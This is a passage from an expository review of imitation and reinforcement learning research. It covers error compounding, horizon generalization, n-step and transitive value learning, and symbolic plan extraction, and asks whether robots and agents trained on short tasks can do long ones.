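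The reliability each skill needs also depends on whether mistakes can be recovered from. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the damage from errors at uTε, where u is the most damage one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on track within a few steps, u is small and the damage grows only in proportion to T. But ε must now be the error rate in the situations the policy itself gets into. The paper's algorithm, DAgger, therefore lets the policy act, asks the expert what it should have done in each situation, adds the answers to the training data and repeats. However, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, being able to ask an expert is no improvement on plain copying.

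Part of the quadratic growth comes from letting every step earn a reward, which gives a longer task more reward to lose. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) instead holds the total reward fixed, as when a robot making popcorn is rewarded only if there is popcorn at the end. The traditional bound then grows in proportion to the number of steps, T.

They also prove that the dependence on length can disappear if one network handles all the steps, the network can represent the expert, the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and training uses the logarithmic loss. This loss heavily penalises a network for giving the expert's action a low probability. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

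The proof relies on matching the expert's actions exactly most of the time, which is feasible for button presses but not for motor commands, which can take any value in a range. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs control problems in which small disturbances die out by themselves, and proves that the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator still grows exponentially with the length of the task. In simulations of one such problem, every trained policy eventually performed worse than doing nothing.

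This result describes the worst case. The walking robot of Foster and colleagues, which also has continuous actions, shows that it needn't happen in practice. Policies that output chunks of actions can avoid the problem, and so can diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. Collecting demonstrations that cover a wider range of situations can also avoid it.

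In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) slightly altered robots' actions in 12 more ordinary tasks, all simulated manipulation, and measured whether the resulting deviation grew or shrank. It rarely shrank by much, even if the policy could choose a new action at every step, but it didn't keep growing exponentially either. In a simple lifting task, the deviation grew substantially from 70% of the starting points when Goyal measured it over eight steps, but from only 21% over 24 steps, because most of the growth came early. The robot usually ends up slightly off course and stays there, which is how hand-off problems begin. Goyal concludes that policies need explicit training in recovery, because ordinary imitation doesn't reliably teach it.

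In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compared chunks with a policy that made a fresh decision at every step but based it on an old observation. Across 90 simulated tasks, the second policy did at least as well. Making fewer decisions therefore can't be what makes chunks help, even though chunks of 20 actions cut the popcorn chore from 3,240 decisions to 162 and so seem to leave fewer chances to go wrong. One reason old observations work is that human operators react late, so what they saw a moment ago predicts their actions better than what they see now.

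### Choosing the sequence

These calculations assume that the robot attempts the right steps. Let q be the probability that it chooses a sequence that would work if it carried out every step correctly. Its chance of success is then q × pⁿ, which can't exceed q even with perfect skills. A robot that always fills both hands before opening the microwave has a q of zero on that chore, however good its grasp. Spot didn't have to choose the order of its steps, because its engineers had supplied it.

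If a robot has to use eight different skills to make popcorn, there are 40,320 ways to order them, and most don't work. Getting better at an individual skill, such as opening doors, doesn't help the robot find an order that does.

Planning also affects the rest of the formula, since a good planner can find a shorter sequence or avoid a skill the robot performs badly. At 95% reliability per skill, a plan with 30 skills succeeds 21% of the time, compared with 8% for one with 50. In other tasks, the number of steps hardly matters. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which fits the same kind of formula to AI systems' results on mathematical programming puzzles, notes that many of the puzzles depend on finding one correct simplification rather than on completing a long derivation without errors. An agent that hasn't found the simplification gains little from making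 fewer errors.

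## Can an agent trained on short tasks do long ones?

An agent could learn to choose the right sequence by practising long tasks, but this takes a lot of time and resources. Rewards arrive late, each demonstration takes minutes, and the number of possible sequences grows with every step. Researchers would much rather train agents on short tasks and have the ability carry over to long ones.

In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) work out when a goal-conditioned policy trained only on nearby goals can succeed on distant ones, which they call horizon generalization. A goal is nearby if the best route to it takes few time steps.

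### Waypoints and one-way distances

Suppose a robot in a maze is heading for a far corner. A planner could help by picking a waypoint on the way and sending the robot there first. A policy is planning invariant if it takes the same action whether its goal is the corner or the waypoint. In symbols, π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w), where s is the current state, g the goal, w the waypoint and a the action. Such a policy already acts as if it had a planner, so adding one can't improve it.

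Myers and colleagues obtain this property from a quasimetric, a kind of distance that can differ between the two directions. The distance d(s, g) from state s to state g is zero if they are the same state and positive otherwise. It also obeys the triangle inequality, d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g), so going through a third state w can't be shorter than the best route. The distances in the two directions must be allowed to differ because many actions, such as cooking popcorn, are hard or impossible to undo.

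The method calculates the distance from a state s to the goal from how often the agent occupies the goal state, with later visits counting for less. It divides the value for an agent that starts at the goal by the value for one that starts at s, then takes the logarithm. In an environment without randomness, the distance equals the number of steps on the shortest route multiplied by a constant. The policy picks the action that leaves the smallest distance to the goal.

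They prove that a policy of this kind can always be planning invariant, provided it breaks ties between equally good actions consistently. Some neural networks are built so that their outputs obey the triangle inequality whatever they have learned, so the inequality holds even between two states that never appeared in the same stretch of training.

### Why short-range success can double

Suppose the policy takes the best action for every pair of states less than c apart, and the agent's goal is less than 2c away. The shortest route to the goal contains a waypoint less than c from both the agent and the goal. Any action that begins a shortest route to this waypoint also begins a shortest route to the goal. The policy already takes such an action when it heads for the waypoint, and because it is planning invariant, it takes the same action when it heads for the goal. The same reasoning then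 applies from the next state.

The policy is therefore optimal for all goals within 2c. Repeating the argument with 2c in place of c extends this range to 4c, then 8c, and so on until the range covers every state the agent can reach. Ten doublings extend a range of 10 metres to more than 10 kilometres.

The proof depends on two demanding conditions. The policy must be optimal for nearby goals from every starting state, and the route must stay within the states that this training covers. Myers and colleagues prove generalization to new pairs of states but explicitly exclude states the agent has never seen.

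Covering every state is feasible in a maze but not in a kitchen, where a state includes the position of every object. Ten objects that can each be in any of 20 places have about ten trillion arrangements. A robot that has only watched people open the microwave with a free hand has not practised starting with both grippers full, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover that state or any route through it.

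The agent's estimates of the distances between states must also be correct. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) notes that a quasimetric structure relates these distances to one another, but doesn't specify which moves are physically possible or which paths are blocked. The agent has to learn that from experience.

### Perfect on short tasks, wrong on long ones

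Without planning invariance, perfect performance on short tasks guarantees nothing about performance on longer ones. Myers and colleagues prove this by taking a policy that is optimal for all goals up to H steps away and changing it so that it takes a wrong first step towards one goal that is H + 1 steps away. Its behaviour on every shorter task stays the same, so no test on short tasks could reveal the fault.

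The example is artificial, and a trained network is unlikely to fail in exactly this way. But it rules out a strong version of the incremental account, in which reliable control over short distances is enough to produce success over long ones. Success over long distances must also depend on something else, such as the structure of the network, the learning method or a planner.

Planning invariance isn't enough by itself either. A policy that acts at random is perfectly planning invariant because it ignores its goal, but it is bad at reaching goals at any distance.

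### When each doubling costs something

Real policies make mistakes, so each doubling of the distance to the goal lowers their success rate. Myers and colleagues model this with a factor η, the fraction of its success rate that a policy keeps when the goal is twice as far away. They assume that η is the same for every doubling and that success is 100% up to some starting distance, which counts as one unit.

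They then define a policy's reach as its success rate added up over all distances. The first unit contributes 1. The stretch from one to two units contributes at least η, the stretch from two to four at least 2η², and the stretch from four to eight at least 4η³. From the third contribution on, each is 2η times the one before, so if η is below 0.5, the total is

reach = 1 + η/(1 − 2η).

For η = 0.1, this gives 1 + 0.1/0.8 = 1.125, so all the success beyond the starting distance adds only an eighth of a unit. When η is 0.5 or more, the contributions no longer shrink, so the reach is infinite.

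| η | Reach | Success at 2 times the distance | At 16 times | At 1,024 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.125 | 10% | 0.01% | almost 0 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 40% | 2.6% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | infinite | 50% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | infinite | 80% | 41% | 11% |

A policy with infinite reach can still fail at most distant goals. With η = 0.5, it fails 15 times out of 16 when the goal is 16 times as far away. The threshold at 0.5 also doesn't support the discontinuous account, because only the infinite sum jumps there, while success at any particular distance rises smoothly with η.

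Assuming a constant η is more optimistic than assuming a constant failure rate per skill, as the formula pⁿ does. If a policy succeeds 80% of the time at twice the distance, a constant η of 0.8 predicts 41% at 16 times the distance. A constant failure rate squares the success rate each time the distance doubles, which gives 17%.

### Mazes, ants and humanoids

The first experiment used a small maze where the agent could move in four directions or stay put. Myers and colleagues recorded 3,000 random walks of 50 steps. Only 14% of possible start-goal pairs occurred together in any walk, so most test routes were new. One policy relied on the average travel times in these recordings. A second policy corrected these times before using them, by repeatedly replacing the time between two states with that of any faster route through a third until the triangle inequality held everywhere. The second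 policy generalized almost perfectly to distant goals, and adding a planner did not help it.

This result is expected because the method is nearly a textbook algorithm for finding shortest paths. A more informative test replaced the table of distances with small neural networks, which learned to identify the later states that followed a given state and action. η was about 0.5 with a network that treats distance as the straight-line gap between two points in an internal space, and about 0.8 with a quasimetric network. Methods whose policies gained less from a planner tended to generalize better over distance, as the theory predicts.

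The next agent was the ant, a simulated four-legged robot that controls eight joints. Every training goal was within 10 metres of the start. Several methods had some success beyond that distance, but none generalized perfectly. Both the learning algorithm and the structure of the network affected how much they succeeded. In a winding ant maze and with a simulated humanoid, the quasimetric network again kept more of its success at double the distance than a standard network did. The values of 0.5 and 0.8 come from the small maze, so they don't describe how well a walking robot generalizes.

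These experiments partly support the idea that short-range practice can produce long-range ability. The agents trained only on nearby goals, and some reached more distant ones without an outside planner. But how far the ability extended depended heavily on how the network represented distance, which was the researchers' choice rather than a result of the agent's skill at walking.

### From one object to four

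*Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to larger mazes and a real robot arm. Its method, MQE, picks a waypoint from a recorded run and trains the network so that the distance to the goal equals the number of steps to the waypoint plus the distance from the waypoint to the goal. The waypoint is sometimes the next state and sometimes a later one. In a giant maze, a simulated humanoid succeeded 26.5% of the time with this mixture, 1.7% when the waypoint was always 50 steps ahead, and 0% when it was always the next state.

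MQE was trained on recordings in which an ant travelled only 4 metres. It succeeded in 27.6% of attempts in a "colossal" maze that can take 4,000 steps to cross. None of the seven other methods exceeded 0.5%.

The robot arm learned from recordings that each showed only one manipulation, such as putting a banana on a plate. In the tests, it received one picture of the finished scene and had to move up to four objects to match it. The table gives the number of successes in 15 trials for MQE and three other methods: GCIQL, a common form of reinforcement learning; TRA, which learns matching representations of present and future states; and GCBC, plain imitation.

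| Task | MQE | GCIQL | TRA | GCBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object | 12 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Move two | 10 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Move three | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Move four | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a drawer | 12 | 5 | 11 | 10 |
| Open a drawer and put an object in it | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

MQE, GCIQL and TRA perform fairly similarly on tasks with one object but very differently on tasks with two or three. Differences in basic skill therefore explain only part of the differences on longer tasks.

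MQE's success rate also drops faster on longer tasks than its results with one object would suggest. If each placement succeeded 80% of the time regardless of the others, the arm would move four objects in about six trials out of 15, but it did so in two. η isn't constant either, since the arm kept 83% of its success rate when the number of objects went from one to two, but only 20% when it went from two to four. In the drawer task, the only one in the table whose steps must happen in a fixed order, MQE succeeded in five trials, while independent steps would predict nearly ten. All of these estimates are rough because each task had only 15 trials.

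*Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) credits such methods with better horizon generalization, but warns that they need stronger assumptions about the problem's structure and can perform worse when those assumptions are wrong.

### Distant goals as poor teachers

Training on distant goals as well can make an agent worse at reaching nearby ones. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) trained policies on goals at various distances and then tested them only on nearby ones. A perfect planner supplied the nearby goals one after another, so every policy faced the same easy steps. Imitation policies that had trained on more distant goals did much worse, while policies trained by reinforcement learning declined less.

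Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that the next few seconds usually reveal which action the agent is taking now, whereas a distant outcome reveals much less. For example, a robot can put three cubes in place in six orders, all ending in the same arrangement, so a picture of the result doesn't show which cube it picked up first. When the goals used in training are distant, they do little to predict the action, and the network learns to rely on the current scene instead. It then makes less use of close goals too.

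Their remedy uses a policy trained on nearby goals as a teacher. A student policy learns to copy both the teacher's actions and how strongly each part of the scene affects them. On a simulated task with three cubes, this raised success from 4% to 30%, but with four cubes success reached only 3%. Short-range skill helped with longer tasks here, but only because the researchers had designed a way to transfer it.

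### Language-model agents without clumsy hands

In robots, bad planning is hard to separate from bad execution. Two studies from 2026 avoid the problem by testing language models on tasks where a program carries out every valid action perfectly.

Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, built a crafting game with alchemy, farming and electronics settings. The model has to combine ingredients to make a target item, using invented recipes it learned in training, and the inventory includes items it doesn't need. The team trained the model from scratch, so it could not have picked up any planning from web text. They varied the length of the tasks in the training data.

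| Training tasks | Success on 1–5 steps | On 6–8 steps | On 9 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short only (1–5 steps) | 89.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Short, plus 5% of the middle-length tasks | 92.5% | 45.1% | 0.8% |
| Short and middle-length | 98.0% | 87.7% | 1.7% |
| Short and middle-length, plus 50% of the long tasks | 98.2% | 88.1% | 74.8% |

The model trained on short tasks failed almost completely at slightly longer ones. Errors accumulating over the extra steps can't explain this. Its success on short tasks, which average three steps, implies it gets each step right about 96% of the time. At that rate it would complete 78% of seven-step tasks, but it completed only 0.4%.

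Men and colleagues conclude that "atomic skills" don't combine by themselves, but their short tasks already involve up to five steps. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that agents fail when tasks exceed the training length than that they fail to combine single skills.

A few longer examples made a big difference. Adding 5% of the long tasks to all the short and middle-length ones in training raised the share of long tasks that the model solved in at least one of eight attempts from 2.7% to 11.5%. But the same model's success rate on middle-length tasks was only 41.6%, less than half that of the model trained without any long examples. The team also describes the rise on middle-length tasks as a sudden jump, but they tested no amount between 0% and 5%, so the improvement could have been gradual within that range.

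Training text that described how each action would change the situation also raised success by 39 percentage points on middle-length tasks and 46 on long ones, compared with text that contained only the actions. This fits the version of the discontinuous account in which planning needs a new mechanism, here a written prediction of what each action will do.

In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), Nie, Lan and colleagues gave models tables of numbers to process in four, eight or sixteen actions, such as sorting rows or selecting columns. At each step the model saw the tables produced so far and chose between two possible actions. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on four-action tasks completed all 20 new tasks of that length, but only 5 out of 20 with eight actions and none with sixteen. When it trained on sixteen-action tasks instead, it completed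 17 out of 20.

The researchers also put the model back on the correct path before each choice, so that earlier mistakes couldn't affect that choice. After the fourth step of the sixteen-action tasks, the model trained on four actions still chose correctly only 50.4% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed between the two options.

The same model could still choose the right actions, however, when it saw only the contents of the tables needed for the next action. In this compact view, it completed all 20 of the eight-action tasks and 18 of the sixteen-action tasks. The compact view also reveals which tables are relevant, so Nie and colleagues tested the effect of that hint by naming the relevant tables in both views. The model then completed 7 out of 20 sixteen-action tasks with all the contents visible and 19 out of 20 in the compact view, so the hint explains only some of the improvement.

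Much of what looked like a planning failure was thus a failure to cope with unfamiliar observations. Longer tasks leave more tables on display, and the model hadn't been trained with so many. Myers and colleagues exclude this situation, in which a longer route leads through states that training didn't cover, from their proof. A robot could have the same trouble late in a chore, when the counter holds more objects than it did in short practice sessions.

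Longer training examples don't always help either. Nie and colleagues also trained a 27-billion-parameter model on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. After training on short tasks alone, the model succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts at short tasks and 5 of 30 at long ones. The long tasks were also of different kinds, so length may not be the cause of that gap. After training on a mixture of lengths, the model matched the reference solution more often at individual steps but completed fewer tasks overall, 27 out of 90 compared with 46 after training on short tasks alone.

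### What this says about bodies

The language-model studies show that an agent can fail at long tasks without being clumsy. Every valid action worked, but the models still failed when the task was longer than those they had practised. Perfecting a robot's grip would therefore not necessarily let it complete longer tasks.

These results can't show what learning to control a body contributes, because none of the models tested learned to control one. Two neighbouring spots in a room have similar routes to the door, so an ant that has learned one route has learned much of the other. Invented potion recipes lack this regularity, so learning one doesn't help with the next. Motor training might therefore generalize over distance better than these results suggest, at least for navigation.

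In other ways, bodies make the problem harder. A wrong action in the table tasks only wastes a turn, but a robot's action can cause problems later. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a robot that rescues a failing grasp but ends up holding the object at an angle that prevents it from putting the object down properly. In *Compose by Focus*, Qi, Chen and Yang (2025) report that robot skills often fail when combining tasks changes the scene, even if a planner has supplied the right order.

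Planning invariance can be tested directly in robots that follow written instructions. *How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026) describes a suitable set-up with 18 simulated kitchen tasks, each made up of shorter tasks the policy was trained on. In one condition, the robot receives a single instruction, such as to prepare coffee. In the other, it receives a new instruction for each phase: pick up the mug, put it under the dispenser, press start. A planning-invariant policy would do equally well in both conditions.

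The robot policies in the *LADDER* benchmark were not planning invariant in this sense, because they did better when a vision-language model gave them one subgoal at a time. *LiLo-VLA* (2026) relies more heavily on outside structure, with a modular system that links short skills, each centred on one object. It averaged 85% on eight real-world tasks of up to eight skills, without demonstrations of the full tasks. Short skills can evidently be enough for a long task, but engineers designed how they fit together in this system.

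## Does more data on basic control lengthen the horizon?

An agent that fails at long tasks may only need more training on basic control. Language models improved greatly as developers trained bigger networks on more text, and robots might improve in the same way with more recordings of robot movement. If the incremental account is right, a huge increase in basic control data should let an agent complete longer tasks.

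*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested this with up to a billion recorded control steps per task, a thousand times the usual amount. It used offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings.

### A billion steps of practice

The recordings came from simple scripts in simulation. In one, a robot arm repeatedly picks up a random cube and puts it somewhere random. In another, the arm presses random buttons, and in a third, a humanoid walks to random places in a maze. None of the scripts uses the test goals, so the recordings are almost entirely practice in low-level skill. For the arm, a billion steps contain about ten million separate actions, such as placing a cube or pressing a button.

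The tests require long combinations of the same actions. In one task, the arm must move eight cubes into a target arrangement. Two others are versions of the puzzle Lights Out, one with 20 buttons and the other with 24. Pressing a button switches its own light and those of its neighbours, so a press that fixes one light can spoil several more. In the last task, the humanoid must cross a giant maze. Park and colleagues made everything else easy by giving the agents exact positions instead of camera images and dropping goals that might require going beyond the recordings.

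The four standard algorithms tested were plain imitation, two methods that estimate the value of each action step by step (IQL and SAC+BC), and one that learns which states tend to follow an action (CRL). None solved all four tasks. On the task with eight cubes, all four scored zero at every dataset size tested.

On the 20-button puzzle, a hundred times more button-pressing data did not raise IQL's success rate, which was 20% with 10 million steps, 20% with 100 million and 19% with a billion. IQL reached one of the five test goals almost every time and never reached the other four. More data did help in the maze, where SAC+BC's success rate rose from 3% with a million steps to 36% with 100 million.

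Larger networks weren't enough either. Park and colleagues trained SAC+BC with up to 591 million parameters, 35 times the original size, which took eight days per run. Performance improved on some tasks but often levelled off, and the agents still couldn't handle eight cubes. They also tried Transformers, larger batches, different learning rates and five times as much training, among other changes. Some helped in the maze, but none worked on every task.

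The same algorithms generally did well with two cubes or 16 buttons when trained on recordings from the same scripts, so the agents could evidently learn to pick up cubes and press buttons. But adding objects makes a task more varied as well as longer. A 20-button puzzle has 16 times as many possible light patterns as a 16-button one, so this comparison alone can't show that length is the problem.

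### How an agent inherits its own errors

Park and colleagues blame the horizon, and in particular temporal-difference learning, the method by which IQL and SAC+BC learn how good an action is. Suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches its goal. The true value of an action is then minus the number of steps remaining. Waiting to see how every attempt ends would be slow and noisy, so the agent updates its estimate Q(s, a) after a single step, towards the target

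r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward for the step, s′ is the state it leads to, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there.

The second part of the target is the agent's own estimate. Its estimate 100 steps from the goal depends on its estimate at 99 steps, which depends on the one at 98, and so on. Each estimate inherits the error in the one it depends on and can add its own. If every estimate adds an error of 0.02 steps in the same direction, the total error is two steps when the goal is 100 steps away, and about 65 steps at the start of the 3,240-step popcorn chore. Taking the maximum makes the error worse because it favours actions that the agent happens to overrate.

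Meanwhile, the differences the agent has to detect get smaller. Zhou and colleagues point out that the advantage of one good action shrinks exponentially with distance to the goal. If reaching the goal is worth one point and γ is 0.999, wasting a step loses about 0.001 points when the goal is one step away, but only about 0.00002 when it is 4,000 steps away. A small accumulated error can easily hide a difference of that size.

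A language model learning to predict the next word doesn't have this problem, because its target is a word that someone actually wrote. This may be why more data and bigger networks worked so much better for text.

### The combination lock

To isolate the effect of length, Park and colleagues built a task in which the agent has no body to control. A lock has H positions, and at each one the agent chooses between two actions. The right action moves it forward one position, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The right actions follow no pattern, so the agent has to memorise all of them. It loses a point on every step until the lock opens.

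One experiment compared two agents on locks from 256 to 4,096 positions long. One agent used the ordinary one-step update, and the other added up the rewards from 64 recorded steps before using its own estimate. On the longest lock, information from the end passes through about 4,096 updates to reach the start with the one-step method, but only 64 with the 64-step method. Both agents have the same correct values to learn.

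As the lock got longer, the one-step agent's performance fell faster than the other agent's. The one-step agent's estimates were also much further from the true values, and the error grew with distance from the end. The training error alone would have shown little of this, because the two agents' estimates matched their own training targets about equally well.

Bigger networks and slower learning barely helped the one-step agent, while the 64-step agent did much better at the default network size. The two agents learned from different recordings because the 64-step agent needed runs of consecutive actions. This difference doesn't explain the one-step agent's disadvantage, since it did even worse when trained on the 64-step agent's recordings.

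Every action in this task works, so poor motor control can't be the cause. But the lock, like the invented recipes in the crafting game, has no pattern for an agent to exploit, so errors may not build up the same way in a maze.

### The same data with a shorter horizon

The 64-step agent uses an n-step return, here with n = 64. The target becomes

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿQ,

where r₁ to rₙ are recorded rewards and Q is the agent's estimate at the end of the stretch. For the robot tasks, Park and colleagues used 50 steps with the cubes and in the maze, and 25 on the puzzles.

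This shortens the chain of estimates, but the policy is still hard to learn. Even with perfect values, it has to learn which movement suits a goal thousands of steps away, and in a maze that can depend on the whole layout. In a hierarchical policy, one network picks a subgoal n steps ahead, and a second network only has to learn how to reach it.

The paper's own method, SHARSA, shortens both horizons. One network, trained by imitation, generates 32 subgoals like those that occur n steps later in the recordings. A second network estimates how useful each would be for reaching the final goal, and a third, also trained by imitation, outputs movements towards the best one. A variant called double SHARSA also generates several candidate movements and selects the best.

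The table gives average success rates with a billion steps of data, except in the maze, where the figures are for 100 million.

| Method | Horizon it shortens | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | neither | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| IQL | neither | 0% | 19% | 12% | 17% |
| CRL | neither | 0% | 19% | 12% | 76% |
| SAC+BC | neither | 0% | 16% | 16% | 36% |
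| SAC+BC with n-step returns | value | 0% | 71% | 36% | 91% |
| Imitation with subgoals | policy | 27% | 5% | 4% | 27% |
| HIQL (similar to IQL, with subgoals) | policy | 22% | 10% | 10% | 76% |
| SHARSA | both | 21% | 96% | 71% | 53% |
| Double SHARSA | both | 16% | 98% | 72% | 68% |

The cleanest comparison is between the two versions of SAC+BC, which had the same data and network size and differed only in how they learned from the recordings. On the 20-button puzzle, n-step returns raised success from 16% to 71%, even though the resulting agent looks ahead no more than the original when it acts.

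On the cube tasks, however, n-step returns made no difference, while adding subgoals to plain imitation raised its success from 0% to 27%. Plain imitation doesn't estimate values, so accumulated value errors can't explain its failure. It may instead fail because training on distant goals makes a network less sensitive to its goal, an effect that Zhou and colleagues found. Mixing unrelated goals into the training data hurt every algorithm they tried, including reinforcement learning.

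SHARSA is far from a general solution. Its 21% success rate with eight cubes comes almost entirely from one test goal, which it reached 99% of the time. Subgoals with plain imitation did slightly better on that task, and n-step returns alone did much better in the maze. More data also sometimes hurt. With eight cubes, SHARSA's success rate fell from 36% with 100 million steps of data to 21% with a billion. This may be because every agent got the same number of updates, so those given a billion steps trained on each one only about five times.

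The amount of data still mattered once the horizon was shorter. On the 20-button puzzle, SHARSA's success rate rose from 0% with a million steps of data to 95% with 10 million, then barely changed with more. The improvement may have been more gradual than these figures suggest, because the study tested no amounts in between and a partly solved puzzle counts as a failure.

These results count against the simplest form of the incremental account. The recordings contained enough information to solve most of the puzzles, but standard algorithms couldn't extract it no matter how much more data they were given. However, Park and colleagues didn't measure how reliably each agent pressed buttons or placed cubes as the data grew, so they haven't shown that control kept improving while success on long tasks did not.

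It is less clear whether SHARSA plans. It does more than react, because it compares several possible futures and acts on the one it estimates is best. But it compares them only one subgoal ahead and relies on a learned estimate for everything after that.

### Halving the distance

N-step returns only divide the number of updates by a constant. With 50-step returns, the popcorn chore would take 65 updates, and a chore twice as long would take 130. *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) instead combines pairs of shorter routes. If the agent knows the distance from the start to a halfway point and from there to the goal, it can add them. In the best case, each round of updates doubles the distance covered, so the popcorn chore needs 12 rounds. This relies on the same triangle inequality as the work on horizon generalization.

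An agent choosing among thousands of possible halfway points between two states tends to pick one whose distance it has underestimated. Transitive RL therefore considers only points on the recorded route between those states. With this restriction, the method often outperformed earlier methods on simulated robot tasks of more than 1,000 steps.

Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, go further by controlling the order of learning. Their method, DCRL, repeatedly splits a recorded route in half until only single steps remain. It learns the single steps first, then pairs, and so on up to the whole route. In a controlled experiment, errors built up much more slowly than with standard updates, which supports the original diagnosis. On the five hardest long tasks in OGBench, which also includes the cube, puzzle and maze tasks, DCRL raised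 the best average score from 55 to 64.

This is probably the closest thing in the literature to long-range competence developing steadily from short-range competence. Yet short stretches weren't enough here either. About half the pieces in such a tree are single steps, and networks trained only on these trees did poorly with distant goals. Jeon and Lee had to add a second kind of training, which uses goals from anywhere in the data and joins parts of different recordings into shorter routes. Removing either kind of training made the results worse.

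A method that joins recorded segments may also treat a lucky outcome as a dependable shortcut, such as a loose grasp that happened to hold in one recording. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by adding back the one-step update, which averages over an action's possible outcomes. The combined method had the highest average success in the paper's comparison on 19 OGBench tasks. One-step updates are thus worth keeping for what happens immediately after an action, but relying on thousands of them in a row causes problems.

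### What a short window can hide

Shortening the horizon can also remove information the agent needs. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) gives a simple example. An agent chooses left or right, then walks down a long corridor with no more choices. At the end it gets one point if it went left and nothing if it went right. If the training software cuts the recordings into short windows that begin after the choice and end before the reward, every window shows the same stretch of corridor. No algorithm that learns only from these windows can tell which choice was better, even with unlimited data and a perfect network.

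In another of their examples, the windows do contain rewards, but the rewards are misleading. At each of 51 steps, the agent can take a point or decline it. If it takes any, it loses 100 points at the end. An agent that counts only the first 51 steps would take every point and finish with −49, while one that always declines finishes with zero.

The objection is correct, but applies more strongly to some methods than others. N-step returns account for what happens after the window by adding the agent's estimate of it. If the recordings include the first choice, and the agent can tell in the corridor which way it went, the value of the final reward can pass back from window to window until it reaches that choice. The information is lost for good when the agent can't tell, as when a robot sees a closed microwave and has no record of whether it put the popcorn in.

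Nidadala and Guthi don't dispute the gains on benchmarks, but argue that such gains depend on tasks in which short windows happen to contain enough information, and that researchers rarely check whether they do. In the scaling study, Park and colleagues acknowledge a related assumption, that SHARSA and n-step returns work best if the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short stretches. If an arm wanders for 40 steps before pressing a button, an n-step return counts the wandering as part of the distance to the goal.

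### Extracting a plan from demonstrations

In all these methods, neural networks choose what to do next. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) describes BISON, a system that instead turns recordings of control into explicit rules.

Besides the demonstrations, BISON needs a list of possible facts and actions, including what each action requires and changes. Picking up a cup, for example, requires a free hand and a robot standing where the cup is. BISON also needs a program that translates the robot's observations into those facts. It uses both to rewrite each demonstration as a short sequence of actions, by noting when the facts change and which action would explain the change.

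Next, it works backwards from the goal. If the goal is a cup on the shelf, the last action was putting it there, which required holding the cup and being at the shelf. Before that, the robot moved to the shelf, which required holding the cup, and so on. BISON then replaces the particular cup and shelf with variables. For moving objects around, this produces four rules, and the robot follows the first that applies:

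1. If it is holding an object at the place where the object belongs, it puts the object down.
2. If it is holding an object somewhere else, it goes to where the object belongs.
3. If its hand is free and it is beside an object that is out of place, it picks the object up.
4. If its hand is free and an object is out of place elsewhere, it goes to that object.

Extracting and generalizing the rules takes milliseconds. A separate neural network with fewer than 33,000 parameters learns from the same demonstrations how to carry out each action.

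Chen and colleagues trained BISON on 200 demonstrations with three objects in each of eight simulated environments, then tested it with one to ten objects. Its average success rate was 79%. In the basic block-moving environment, BISON succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 33% for a network that received the same facts about the scene but had no access to the symbolic actions. A small VLA called SmolVLA completed no tasks, but that comparison isn't fair because SmolVLA worked from images and text, while BISON received processed descriptions of the scene.

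So demonstrations of basic control can contain enough information for much longer tasks. But people, or another AI model, first had to supply the concepts for expressing that information, such as "holding" and "free hand". The robot didn't discover from its movements that these were worth tracking. This fits the version of the discontinuous account in which planning needs a new mechanism, and partly fits the separate-source account, since the concepts came from elsewhere.

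BISON's rules can solve problems with 10,000 objects in under a minute when no robot has to carry out the solution. The system plans less far ahead than that number suggests. The proof that its rules extend to any number of objects assumes that the robot can achieve the parts of the goal independently and in any order, as when it sets out cups. When BISON failed in the simulations, it was often because the low-level network drifted into situations that the demonstrations didn't cover, so the robot couldn't perform the next action even though the rules had chosen the right one.

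## Do new abilities appear suddenly as networks get larger?

Park and colleagues gained little from larger networks, but they used an algorithm that learns from its own estimates. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm that doesn't, and made its networks deeper by adding layers, the successive stages of computation between input and output. They report that simulated robots' scores often jumped at a particular depth, and that new behaviours appeared with the jumps. On its face, this supports the view that new abilities appear suddenly as networks grow.

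### Matching moments to outcomes

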